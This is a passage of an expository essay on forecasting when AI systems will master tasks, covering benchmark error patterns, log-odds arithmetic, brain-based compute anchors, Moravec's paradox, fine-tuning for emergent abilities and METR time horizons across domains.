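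People who follow the field closely were also surprised by Anthropic's acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz says he was not surprised, but he gives no earlier forecast of his own that could be scored.

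### Which way the errors lean

Comparing the errors in log-odds puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. MMLU's scores are corrected for guessing.

| Forecast | Expected | Reached | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section | 14% | 33% | 1.1 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple tooling, January 2026 | 54% | about 74% | 0.9 too low |
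| Cybench, strong tooling, January 2026 | 66% | about 80% | 0.7 too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 43% | 57% | 0.6 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, strong tooling, January 2026 | 87% | about 81% | 0.5 too high |

Five of the six forecasts were too low, as were Ho and colleagues' backtest, the forecast based on a seven-month doubling time, and both S-curve ceilings. These misses are not independent, so they don't justify adding a fixed correction to every forecast. Reasoning models explain many of them, and a forecaster who now uses the faster rate has already allowed for their effect. Large surprises also attract more attention than forecasts that turn out about right, so they are probably over-represented in lists like this.

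Forecasts can be much too high when they use a benchmark trend to predict practical work. Naam compares estimates based on capability scores with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own research. He finds that AI agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google, both at an 80% success rate. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Some of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and staff who know the work can be several times faster. According to Naam, METR estimates that difference at up to tenfold, which would still leave a factor of three or four.

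Errors in the table also seem to shrink as a task moves further past the first threshold. The best score on MATH was about 7% when forecasters made their predictions, which missed by 1.9 log-odds units. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at about 33% with simple tooling, where the forecast missed by 0.9, and at 62% with strong tooling, where it missed by 0.5. All three forecasts looked 10 or 11 months ahead. But three cases are very few, and the MATH forecast came from people while the other two came from a fitted curve.

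The uncertainty in Pimpale and colleagues' own forecasts follows a similar pattern. They expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% with strong tooling around March 2026, with a 95% interval just under two years wide. For Cybench, where scores were lower, the interval for the same milestone was three years. The interval for matching human experts on RE-Bench was nearly eight years, partly because they had results from only eight models.

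Low scores may also lead forecasters to expect benchmarks to be solved later than they are. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the available scores lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve.

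## Why near-zero scores say little about when AI will begin

A forecaster who knows only that the best AI systems score 1% on each of two benchmarks cannot tell which score will reach 50% first. Suppose that the log-odds of success rise by 1 unit a year on one benchmark and by 6 on the other. A climb from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 units, so systems will need 4.6 years to solve half of the slower benchmark but only about nine months for the faster one. Both rates are realistic, since the estimate for WeirdML was 1.1 units a year and scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by 5.7.

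A single score determines the product α(C − D) in the S-curve equation, but not the slope α or the gap C − D between capability and difficulty. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the slower benchmark has a slope of about 1.8 and a difficulty 2.5 units above the capability of today's best models. The faster one has a slope of about 10.9 and a difficulty 0.4 units above that capability.

Forecasters can estimate the rate from later scores. Suppose systems reach 5% on one of the benchmarks and 20% a year later. The log-odds rose by 1.56 units that year, and at that rate the score will reach 50% in about 11 more months. This estimate is still rough. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.5 to 2.6 units a year, so even if 20% is exactly right, the score could take from six months to two and a half years to reach 50%.

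Repeated scores of zero are less helpful because zero has no finite log-odds. One model might succeed on 1 in 10,000 attempts and a later model on 1 in 100. Both would probably score zero on a test of 50 tasks, although the improvement is as large in log-odds as going from 1% to 50%. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 was much more capable.

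Ho and colleagues warn that, because of the same lack of information, they have probably overestimated the difficulty of new benchmarks. When nearly all scores are close to zero, a shallow slope with a high difficulty can fit them about as well as a steep slope with a lower difficulty. A forecaster who chooses the shallow slope will expect a long wait before models do well. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, and they rated FrontierMath Tier 4 as one of the harder ones. GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of it within a year. This result is consistent with the warning but doesn't prove it, because models also improved during that year.

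### Adding the wait to the climb

When every AI system fails at a task, a forecaster has to estimate both how long systems will take to pass the first threshold and how long they will then take to reach a high score. Suppose they have a 20% chance each year of passing the threshold, and the climb to a high score then takes 18 months. To reach a high score within three years, they have to pass the threshold in the first 18 months. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8^1.5, or about 28%.

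The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. Each figure is the chance that AI masters the task within three years.

| Yearly chance of a first success | 6-month climb | 12-month climb | 18-month climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 43% | 36% | 28% |
| 50% | 82% | 75% | 65% |

The yearly chance that scores start to climb matters much more than how long the climb takes, and it is harder to estimate. Past benchmarks give some idea of whether a climb will take six months or 18, but a series of zero scores gives a forecaster little reason to prefer a yearly chance of 20% to one of 5%.

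Even if a forecaster knew that the yearly chance of a first success was exactly 20%, the 90% interval for the wait would run from about three months to 13 years. If the climb in scores after that averaged 18 months, with a standard deviation of six months, the wait would account for about 99% of the variance in the total time.

A first success therefore changes the forecast abruptly. In this example, it brings the expected date of mastery forward by about three years, from a median of 4.6 years away to 18 months away.

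Years of failure provide some evidence about when the first success will come. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of a first success is either 5% or 50%, and considers both equally likely. The overall chance for the coming year is then 27.5%. After three years without a success, the 5% figure has become much more plausible, and the chance for the fourth year falls to about 11%. But this calculation assumes the chance is the same every year. If models are improving, failures by older models are weaker evidence about what next year's models will do.

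### Forecasts based on the AI of the day

When forecasters have no trend to extend, they may assume that future AI will be a better version of the AI they know. Erdil gives several examples, including Ng's table, Frey and Osborne's study and Acemoglu's growth estimate. Some of the original works are more cautious than his summary suggests, and not all of them were meant as forecasts of AI a decade ahead.

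Ng's 2016 table described what AI could and could not do at the time, and Erdil presents it that way. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, explained his approach in a talk at Stanford that Lynch (2017) reported on. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, he said that almost all of AI's economic value came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to turn an input, such as an email, into a response, such as whether it is spam. Ng qualified this with "at least today, and the future may be different".

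He had also given Baidu's product managers a rule of thumb that AI can probably automate, now or soon, anything a typical person can do with at most one second of thought. They needed to know which features they could put into products, and someone had previously told them to assume that AI could do anything. Ng called the rule imperfect. It would have failed as a long-range forecast, since it leaves out most programming and mathematics, but Ng did not expect AI to stay within narrow limits. In the same talk, he said he struggled to think of an industry that AI would not transform in the next several years.

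The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued more broadly in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines* that advances in AI amount to a fall in the cost of prediction. Erdil thinks that they generalised from supervised learning, which dominated the field between 2012 and 2019, and that generative AI then proved them wrong.

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb disagree, arguing in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024) that tools that write and draw are still prediction engines. In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *The Economics of AI* (2024), Agrawal explains that a chatbot works by predicting the next word. In his view, much of the progress in AI has come from treating tasks such as driving and translation as prediction problems, which few people had done before. Gans, Goldfarb and Agrawal also limited their book's comparison with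 science fiction to "the current generation of AI".

This defence works, but it leaves the concept with little use as a forecast. If driving, translation and writing all count as prediction, it is hard to name a task that the concept rules out, and the concept doesn't indicate when AI will manage any of these three. Agrawal admits that he and his co-authors had imagined such uses of AI in 2018 but didn't expect them so soon. He adds that ChatGPT's quality surprised most language researchers in November 2022. They knew about its weaker predecessors, but nobody knew how much a model would improve when OpenAI made it far larger.

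Frey and Osborne did look further ahead. Erdil quotes the passage where they start their argument, which says that computers need a programmer to specify every contingency. *The Future of Employment* goes on to say that large datasets were already letting computers do tasks without explicit rules. As evidence, Frey and Osborne cite a 2003 paper by the economist David Autor and colleagues, which classed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as non-routine tasks. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne thought that engineers understood both problems well enough to automate many related tasks. They also expected that programs would eventually learn from databases of code to write software to a person's specification.

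They forecast that three kinds of work would probably resist automation for "the next decade or two": work that requires complex perception and handling of objects, creative work, and work that depends on social skills such as persuasion and care. Their caution about physical work held up for at least 12 years. In 2025, Erdil himself wrote that AI would perform very poorly on a good robotics benchmark if one existed.

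Their predictions about conversation were less successful. They noted that no chat program had ever convinced the judges of an annual contest that it was human, and thought that programs would need a great deal of common sense that people find hard to put into words. Agrawal thinks that by 2022 ChatGPT's writing was in many cases indistinguishable from a person's.

Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating creativity was stating human creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. Image generators avoided that obstacle by learning from examples, so Erdil's criticism is fair on this point. But Frey and Osborne were forecasting the automation of whole occupations, and a program that draws well does not do everything a fashion designer does. Their forecast about jobs could therefore turn out better than their account of what machines would be able to do.

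Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, so it cannot be defended as a short-term forecast. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu gets this figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each.

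In Erdil's reconstruction, 4.6% of tasks become 15% cheaper, which gives 0.69%, close to the published figure. Erdil gets 0.8% because he counts a 15% cut in cost as a 17.6% rise in productivity (1/0.85). The 15% cut follows from assuming that AI saves 30% of a task's labour cost and that labour is half of the total cost. The share of affected tasks worth automating, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision, not of language models.

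Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will be able to do. If AI could do 60% of them by the end of the decade instead of 20%, and nothing else changed, the gain would triple to about 2%. If half of those tasks were also worth automating, the gain would be 4.5%.

Acemoglu argues that even his own estimate may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Some later gains, he says, will have to come from harder tasks, in which good decisions depend on context and success has no objective measure. This is a reason to expect smaller savings on hard tasks, but it is not a response to Erdil's objection about tasks that AI could not do at all in 2024.

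Erdil also mentions a much longer forecast by the economist Robin Hanson. In 2012, Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take another century or more. It is too early to score that forecast. Erdil chose his examples to illustrate underestimation and does not count similar forecasts that held up, so his examples are better evidence that the error happens than of how common it is.

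### Whether steady progress produces sudden abilities

Some people who expect AI to gain new abilities suddenly also accept that its general ability is growing steadily. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that METR's time horizons have followed a fairly smooth curve. It argues that a small change in an underlying quantity can have a very large effect once that quantity crosses a threshold.

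One of its examples is nuclear fission, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 100 neutrons produce 99 in the next generation, the reaction dies out, and after 1,000 generations less than one neutron remains for every 20,000 at the start. If every 100 produce 101, the number of neutrons grows about 21,000-fold over the same period. Adding a little uranium is enough to move the reaction from the first case to the second.

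The other example is human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, and the main visible difference is size, with human brains three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. According to the page, nobody knows which change made the difference. It might have been language, abstract thought, or a combination of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. The page therefore makes no claim about how close AI is to a similar threshold.

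These examples show that thresholds can exist, but they don't help much in forecasting progress on a particular task. Fission is explosive because the neutrons released in each generation trigger the next. AI systems that build better AI systems could form a similar loop, but solving a puzzle or drawing a floor plan does not by itself make the next model better. Human evolution is a single case, and a change that was sudden by evolutionary standards could still have taken many thousands of years.

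Steady progress can also lead to a slow transition, since it looks sudden only when the log-odds of success rise quickly. At the average pace of chess programs, going from a 10% score to a 90% score against the same opponent would have taken almost 18 years.

The case for gradual entry is that systems usually have some of the skills for a task before they can complete it. For example, a system might start with 50% accuracy on each step of the ten-step task from the dispute over emergent abilities, again with independent errors. If its log-odds of getting a step right rise by 1 a year, its scores will be as follows.

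| Years | Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 4% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 83% |

Someone who tests only the whole task will probably see no successes at first, then a jump from 4% to 62% between the first and third years. Testing the steps will show steady improvement from the beginning, which a forecaster can use to calculate that success on the whole task will reach 50% after about 2.6 years. That forecast doesn't depend heavily on knowing the exact number of steps, since a forecaster who assumed 30 would predict a date only a little over a year too late.

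The calculation doesn't work if the system lacks one of the skills entirely. A system that is 95% accurate on nine steps but always fails the tenth will always fail the task. If developers then raise its accuracy on the tenth step to 95%, its success rate on the whole task jumps from zero to 60%. On their site, Yudkowsky and Soares raise this possibility for long-term memory and continuous learning, two weaknesses that might be holding AI back now. In such a case, progress on the other nine steps would not help anyone predict when the breakthrough will come.

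The site also concedes that some past surprises had a gradual history. Researchers could plot how various methods had been improving before AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and could show that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was not much better than its rivals. But they plotted these graphs after the event. Go programs had been beating human beginners since at least 1987, and that partial skill did not indicate that they would overtake the best players 30 years later rather than 15 or 60.

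A system that is improving at every step of a task and a system that cannot do one step at all can both score zero on the whole task. Testing the steps separately would distinguish the two systems. Such tests help a forecaster most when someone has repeated them over time and knows how good a system must be at each step to complete the whole task. But for long, open-ended work such as running a research project, it is hard even to list the skills required.

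## Ways to forecast tasks that AI cannot yet do

Forecasters who have no scores to extrapolate can draw evidence from the human brain, what makes a task easy to learn, the failures of weaker models, and progress on related tasks. None of these gives a precise date, but each can rule out some dates or make them less likely.

### Reasoning from the human brain

People can do many tasks that AI cannot, so the resources of a human brain must be enough for those tasks, given the right algorithm. Erdil bases four conditions on this argument. A developer who met all of them should be able to build a neural network for any cognitive task a person can do.

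| Resource | Amount that should be enough | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to run the network | 10¹⁵ operations a second | estimates of the brain's own computation |
| Computation to train it | 10²⁴ operations | 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years |
| Training algorithm | much smaller than 100 megabytes, and findable with much less than 10⁴⁵ operations | the size of the genome, and physical limits on how much computation evolution could have done |
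| Training data | as much as a person takes in over a lifetime | human learning |

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) shows how to estimate the number of operations a second needed to match the brain's abilities. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The estimate for training rises in proportion, so at 10¹⁷ operations a second, 30 years of learning would take 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁴.

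*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) bases the condition on the algorithm on an argument about the genome. Storing the strength of 100 trillion synapses would take about 100 terabytes, and by Erdil's count the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, or 250,000 times less. The genome therefore cannot contain what an adult brain knows. At most it can specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. On this view, evolution was a search for a good learning algorithm, and each person then trains their own network from scratch.

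In March 2025, Erdil thought that developers could already meet the other three conditions for most tasks. Only the algorithm was missing, so he estimated the chance of finding it. He put the computation used on AI so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and the most the search could need at 10⁴⁵. He assumed that the required amount was equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between those limits (a log-uniform distribution). He expected cumulative computation to grow about a thousandfold, or three factors of ten, by the end of the decade. If the total so far is 10³⁰, 15 factors of ten remain, so the chance of success is 3/15, or 20%. If it is 10²⁶, 19 remain, and the chance is 16%. Erdil halved the 20% because the model might be wrong, which left a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

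### How much depends on the log-uniform assumption

Erdil chose the log-uniform distribution because he had no simple way to narrow the range, not because of evidence that each factor of ten is equally likely. The result depends mostly on the upper limit. If a search needed at most 10³⁵ operations, the chance before halving would be 60% instead of 20%. If it might need as many as 10⁵⁰, the chance would only fall to 15%. A higher limit is possible because imitating evolution on computers would also require simulating the world in which animals lived and competed.

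The assumption also means that each failure raises the chance of success on the next attempt. If developers have not found the algorithm after the first thousandfold increase, 12 factors of ten remain, and the chance for the next thousandfold rises to 25%. In the earlier example with yearly chances of 5% and 50%, three years of failure lowered the chance of success, because they were evidence that the task was hard. A forecaster who suspects that developers are searching in the wrong place should not become more optimistic each time they fail.

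Erdil considers 10% too low because developers have options that evolution lacked. They can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training or on running the system, and they can spread the cost of training over every copy of a model. He does not say how much these options add. In his model, they would mean that a less efficient algorithm is good enough, and that such an algorithm takes less searching to find. If the upper limit fell by five orders of magnitude, the chance before halving would rise from 20% to 30%. Reaching 50% would require a fall of nine orders of magnitude.

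A more basic problem is that the 10% estimate is for matching people at everything, so it helps little in forecasting when AI will begin to do a particular task, such as architectural drawing or legal research. The four conditions should be sufficient for every cognitive task, but most tasks probably don't need all of them. AI systems learned to play Go, write software and solve research-level mathematics before anyone had found an algorithm as good as the brain's in general.

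### How an earlier brain-based forecast did

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, whose central dates for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) were in the 2050s. Cotra estimated how much computation such a system would need, mostly by comparison with the brain, and how quickly developers could supply it. It is too early to judge those dates, but her estimate of how quickly the supply of computation would grow can be checked.

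Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's figures with actual growth, using a 2025 review by John Crox and data from Epoch AI. Cotra's figures implied that effective computation, which counts both the computation available and how efficiently algorithms use it, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, as available computation grew by a factor of 3.6 and algorithms became 3 times as efficient.

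Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year instead of 200%. Her main source was a study of six image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. That implies an improvement of 68% a year, but she used a lower figure because researchers had been working directly on that narrow problem, and nobody could yet do so for general intelligence. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

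A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times. When Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI risk, had criticised the original as overconfident because it treated such inputs as fixed numbers instead of ranges. Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that *Astral Codex Ten* now treats as typical.

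So the comparison with brains, strange as it looks, did less to throw off the forecast than an error in an ordinary growth rate. This is somewhat reassuring about Erdil's estimate, although his result depends more on the range he searches than on growth. If cumulative computation rose ten-thousandfold instead of a thousandfold, his estimate would rise from 20% to 27%.

### Ranking tasks by how easily AI can learn them

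Forecasters can also try to predict the order in which AI will take on tasks. Many start from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests and at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. As another example, Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not draw an outline around each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

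Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving had been evolving for far longer than abstract thought. Erdil thinks a skill's age is not enough to explain the difficulty, because basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He proposes that a skill is hard to replicate if it is old and also made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Communication did not make a large difference, because being good at it was of little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it.

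To apply the idea to a new task, he also suggests comparing typical people with the best ones after equal training. Where evolution has strongly selected for a skill, nearly everyone is good at it and it looks easy. A large gap, as in mathematical research, suggests that evolution never refined the skill and that AI may reach human level sooner. Erdil treats this as one signal among several. Plentiful training data also lets AI learn a task sooner, since today's systems need far more examples than people do.

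In December 2024, this reasoning led him to expect early automation of software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and music. He also included parts of senior management, though he expected AI to help managers more than replace them. He expected work that depends on dexterity, such as plumbing, surgery and car repair, to be automated later. In-person work that needs little dexterity, such as teaching and pharmacy, would not necessarily come late.

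By late 2026, mathematics had gone as he expected, with the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 close to 100%. The prediction was not very bold, because OpenAI had shown the o3 preview in the same month as his essay. Computer use, meaning work through an ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard, came later than mathematics. An older comparison by Epoch AI used OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. People scored about 73%, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. At about that time, similar systems could solve competition mathematics problems that most people cannot. Physical skills came later still. In early 2026, playing football remained a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines.

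### Whether the paradox predicts anything

That example comes from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Narayanan thinks the pattern appears because researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the two kinds of difficulty seem opposed.

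This is a strong objection to the paradox as a general law. It matters less for Erdil's version, since he explicitly rejects the idea that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. Forecasters also usually ask about jobs that people already do, which excludes most of the tasks that are hard for both. But no one has systematically tested the order of automation within those jobs either.

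Narayanan also objects that even if the paradox can be used to rank tasks by difficulty, it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do them. People cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until neural networks greatly improved it around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind those networks before Moravec published his book, but they did not yet train them on graphics processors. Someone relying on the paradox in 2011 would have correctly classed vision as hard, but would have had no warning that AI was about to get much better at it. Narayanan warns against assuming that robotics will stay hard.

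Another guess is that AI is limited by whether a system can easily check its answers. A chess program can play millions of games and find out at once who won each one, but a system that writes millions of legal arguments gets no such feedback.

Mathematics and programming cannot show which explanation is better, because both are recent skills in evolutionary terms and have answers that a computer can often check. Tasks that are recent but hard to check are more informative. One such task is designing new AI evaluations, which models failed to do in METR's test. The task is abstract, takes place entirely on a computer, and relies on skills far too new for evolution to have refined, so Erdil's evolutionary argument implies that AI would learn it early. The models' failure fits the explanation based on checking better, but this is a single test, and a shortage of training data could also explain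 the failure.

### Many attempts at the same task

Earlier sections showed how partial credit and separate tests of each step can reveal progress before a model first completes a task. When a task gives no partial credit, testers can run the same model many times, because a model that never succeeds in a normal test may still succeed on rare occasions. If its success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a model with a success rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

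Two such measurements are enough to estimate a trend. Suppose a model succeeds 2 times in 20,000 attempts, and its successor a year later succeeds 20 times. The rate has risen from 0.01% to 0.1%, or by 2.3 log-odds units. If the log-odds keep rising at that pace, the success rate will reach 10% in about two more years. This forecast is very uncertain because the first rate is based on only two successes. Even if the second rate is exactly right, the 95% interval for the first means the success rate could reach 10% anywhere from just over one year to about four and a half years after the second measurement.

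If a model's success rate on a task is p, a tester needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At a rate of 0.01%, that is 30,000 attempts, which is practical for a short programming exercise but not for a project that takes a model days.

Repeated attempts also require a very accurate check. If the scoring program accepts 1 in 1,000 bad answers, it will accept about 20 bad answers in 20,000 attempts, alongside the 2 real successes, so ten of every eleven apparent successes will be false. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful for tasks such as formal proofs, where a program can verify the result and a lucky guess is practically impossible. They are useless on a multiple-choice test, where any model will eventually pick the right option.

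### Fine-tuning weaker models

A more elaborate method is to fine-tune weak models, which means training them further on examples of one task, and see how much it helps. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict in this way when language models would pass the first threshold, using only models that had not passed it. As in the earlier experiments with practice questions, fine-tuning let weaker models begin to succeed, and with more examples, even weaker ones did.

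They measured a model's strength by its loss, L, which is lower the better the model predicts text. In their equation, accuracy stays at a floor B until the loss falls below a threshold E, and then rises in a straight line:

accuracy = B + A × max(E(n) − L, 0), where E(n) = k(ln n)^q + m.

Here n is the number of practice examples, and A, B, k, q and m are constants chosen to fit the data best. The researchers fine-tuned saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data, often including sets of only a few hundred examples, and found the threshold for each amount. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. The threshold at that point is the forecast for a model that has not been fine-tuned.

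The researchers tested this on four benchmarks, using models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find the true thresholds. All four forecasts were within 0.1 units of loss, the margin they had set for success. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked.

| Benchmark | Training computation at the threshold, relative to the strongest model used |
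|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

If developers increase training computation 3.6-fold a year, as in the figures from *Astral Codex Ten*, a 4.3-fold lead gives about 14 months of warning and a 1.9-fold lead gives six. Snell and colleagues cite an OpenAI forecast that looked ahead by a factor of 1,000, or more than five years at the same pace, on tasks where smaller models already had some success. The difference roughly measures how much further ahead forecasters can predict once models have begun to succeed at a task.

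These were backtests on tasks that larger models could already do. The researchers also made one real forecast, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of them. The two smaller models solved 0.04%, and the one with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16%. The researchers predicted that models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because that required a larger model trained on the same data. The gap between 70 and 325 billion parameters was 0.15 units of loss, so at that scale an error of 0.1 units could mean being wrong about model size by a factor of almost three.

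The method is harder to use on newer reasoning models because it assumes that a model's loss on ordinary text shows how capable it is. These models gained much of their ability from a later stage of training, so their performance can jump without a matching fall in that loss. The Pythia experiments showed that random starting values also affect when a model learns a skill. Snell and colleagues used a single training run at each size, so part of any forecast error would have been due to chance.

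The method also needs practice examples for the task. Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning works as well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those in which a model acts on its own over many steps, and these are often the tasks people most want to forecast. A simpler version of the test is still informative. If a current model begins to succeed after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, developers can probably get a model to do the task by choosing to train for it, regardless of the current model's official score.

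### Borrowing a trend from other tasks

When AI fails at long tasks but succeeds at short ones of the same kind, forecasters can use the trend in time horizons to estimate when it will succeed at the long ones. In METR's fitted curves, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. A model should therefore succeed on 5% of tasks that are 30 times as long as its 50% time horizon. For tasks that take a person 40 hours, the success rate should pass 5% when the horizon reaches 80 minutes, and 50% when it reaches 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the rise from 5% to 50% takes about 20 months.

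That calculation works within one kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined whether the trend applies to other kinds by comparing software with several other fields. METR took nine existing benchmarks for which it could find or estimate how long the tasks take people, and estimated the time horizon that best fit each model's published scores. It ran almost no new tests. For self-driving cars, it used a separate method based on the time between failures.

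| Field | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful value | none |

Computer use was about 50 times behind, which is between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, the lag is just under two years, and METR also estimates about two years. A forecaster in March 2025 could have used this lag to predict that computer use would reach a horizon of around 100 minutes in early 2027. They could not confirm the forecast with OSWorld, because most of its tasks take people only a minute or two.

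The forecast depends far more on the assumed rate of improvement than on the size of the lag. If computer use had improved at the pace of Tesla's software, covering the same distance would have taken more than nine years. METR suggested in 2025 that fields with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. A two-minute horizon would grow to about 13 hours in five years if it doubled every seven months, and to more than 1,000 hours if it doubled every four months.

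Some tasks have no usable time horizon because longer ones are not much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR thinks the gap is small because a question about a long video needs no more steps of reasoning than one about a short video. Price was no better as a substitute for length, since OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones in a benchmark of freelance programming. Before borrowing a time-horizon trend, a forecaster should check that existing models do worse as tasks get longer.

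### Whether late starters catch up

A borrowed trend is only useful if AI improves at the usual rate on tasks where it starts succeeding late. METR had data on only one field with short horizons, computer use, and considered that too little to tell whether late fields catch up or stagnate. AI was improving about as fast at computer use as at software, and about five times more slowly at self-driving. But computer use and self-driving differ in more than their starting dates. Tesla's self-driving figures come from real roads, where a car must handle rare situations safely. The computer-use tasks in OSWorld can be scored automatically, and developers can train AI on similar tasks.

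The score increases in the earlier table are evidence for catching up. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Remote Labor Index were all 5% or less in 2025 or 2026, then rose fast enough to satisfy Weil's rule. But all three measure work on a computer, and people create benchmarks mostly for tasks on which they expect progress soon. METR says the same about its own sample, and notes that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks hardly test.

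It would therefore be sensible to forecast a new office task using the software trend, with a wide margin of error. METR's comparison includes only one rate for physical work, the one for self-driving, and a forecaster should hesitate to assume a much faster rate without separate evidence. In 2026, METR still expected time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

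### How often technologies jump

All of these methods could miss a sudden breakthrough, so it helps to know how common breakthroughs are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

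Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. Many of these jumps depended on poor data or on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that was clear however the researchers analyzed it. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight. According to Grace (2020), another five events caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

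On average, a trend had one clear jump of more than a century's progress every thousand years. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. Two of the 38 trends were about AI. Neither AlexNet's results in image recognition nor the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 included a jump of more than ten years' progress.

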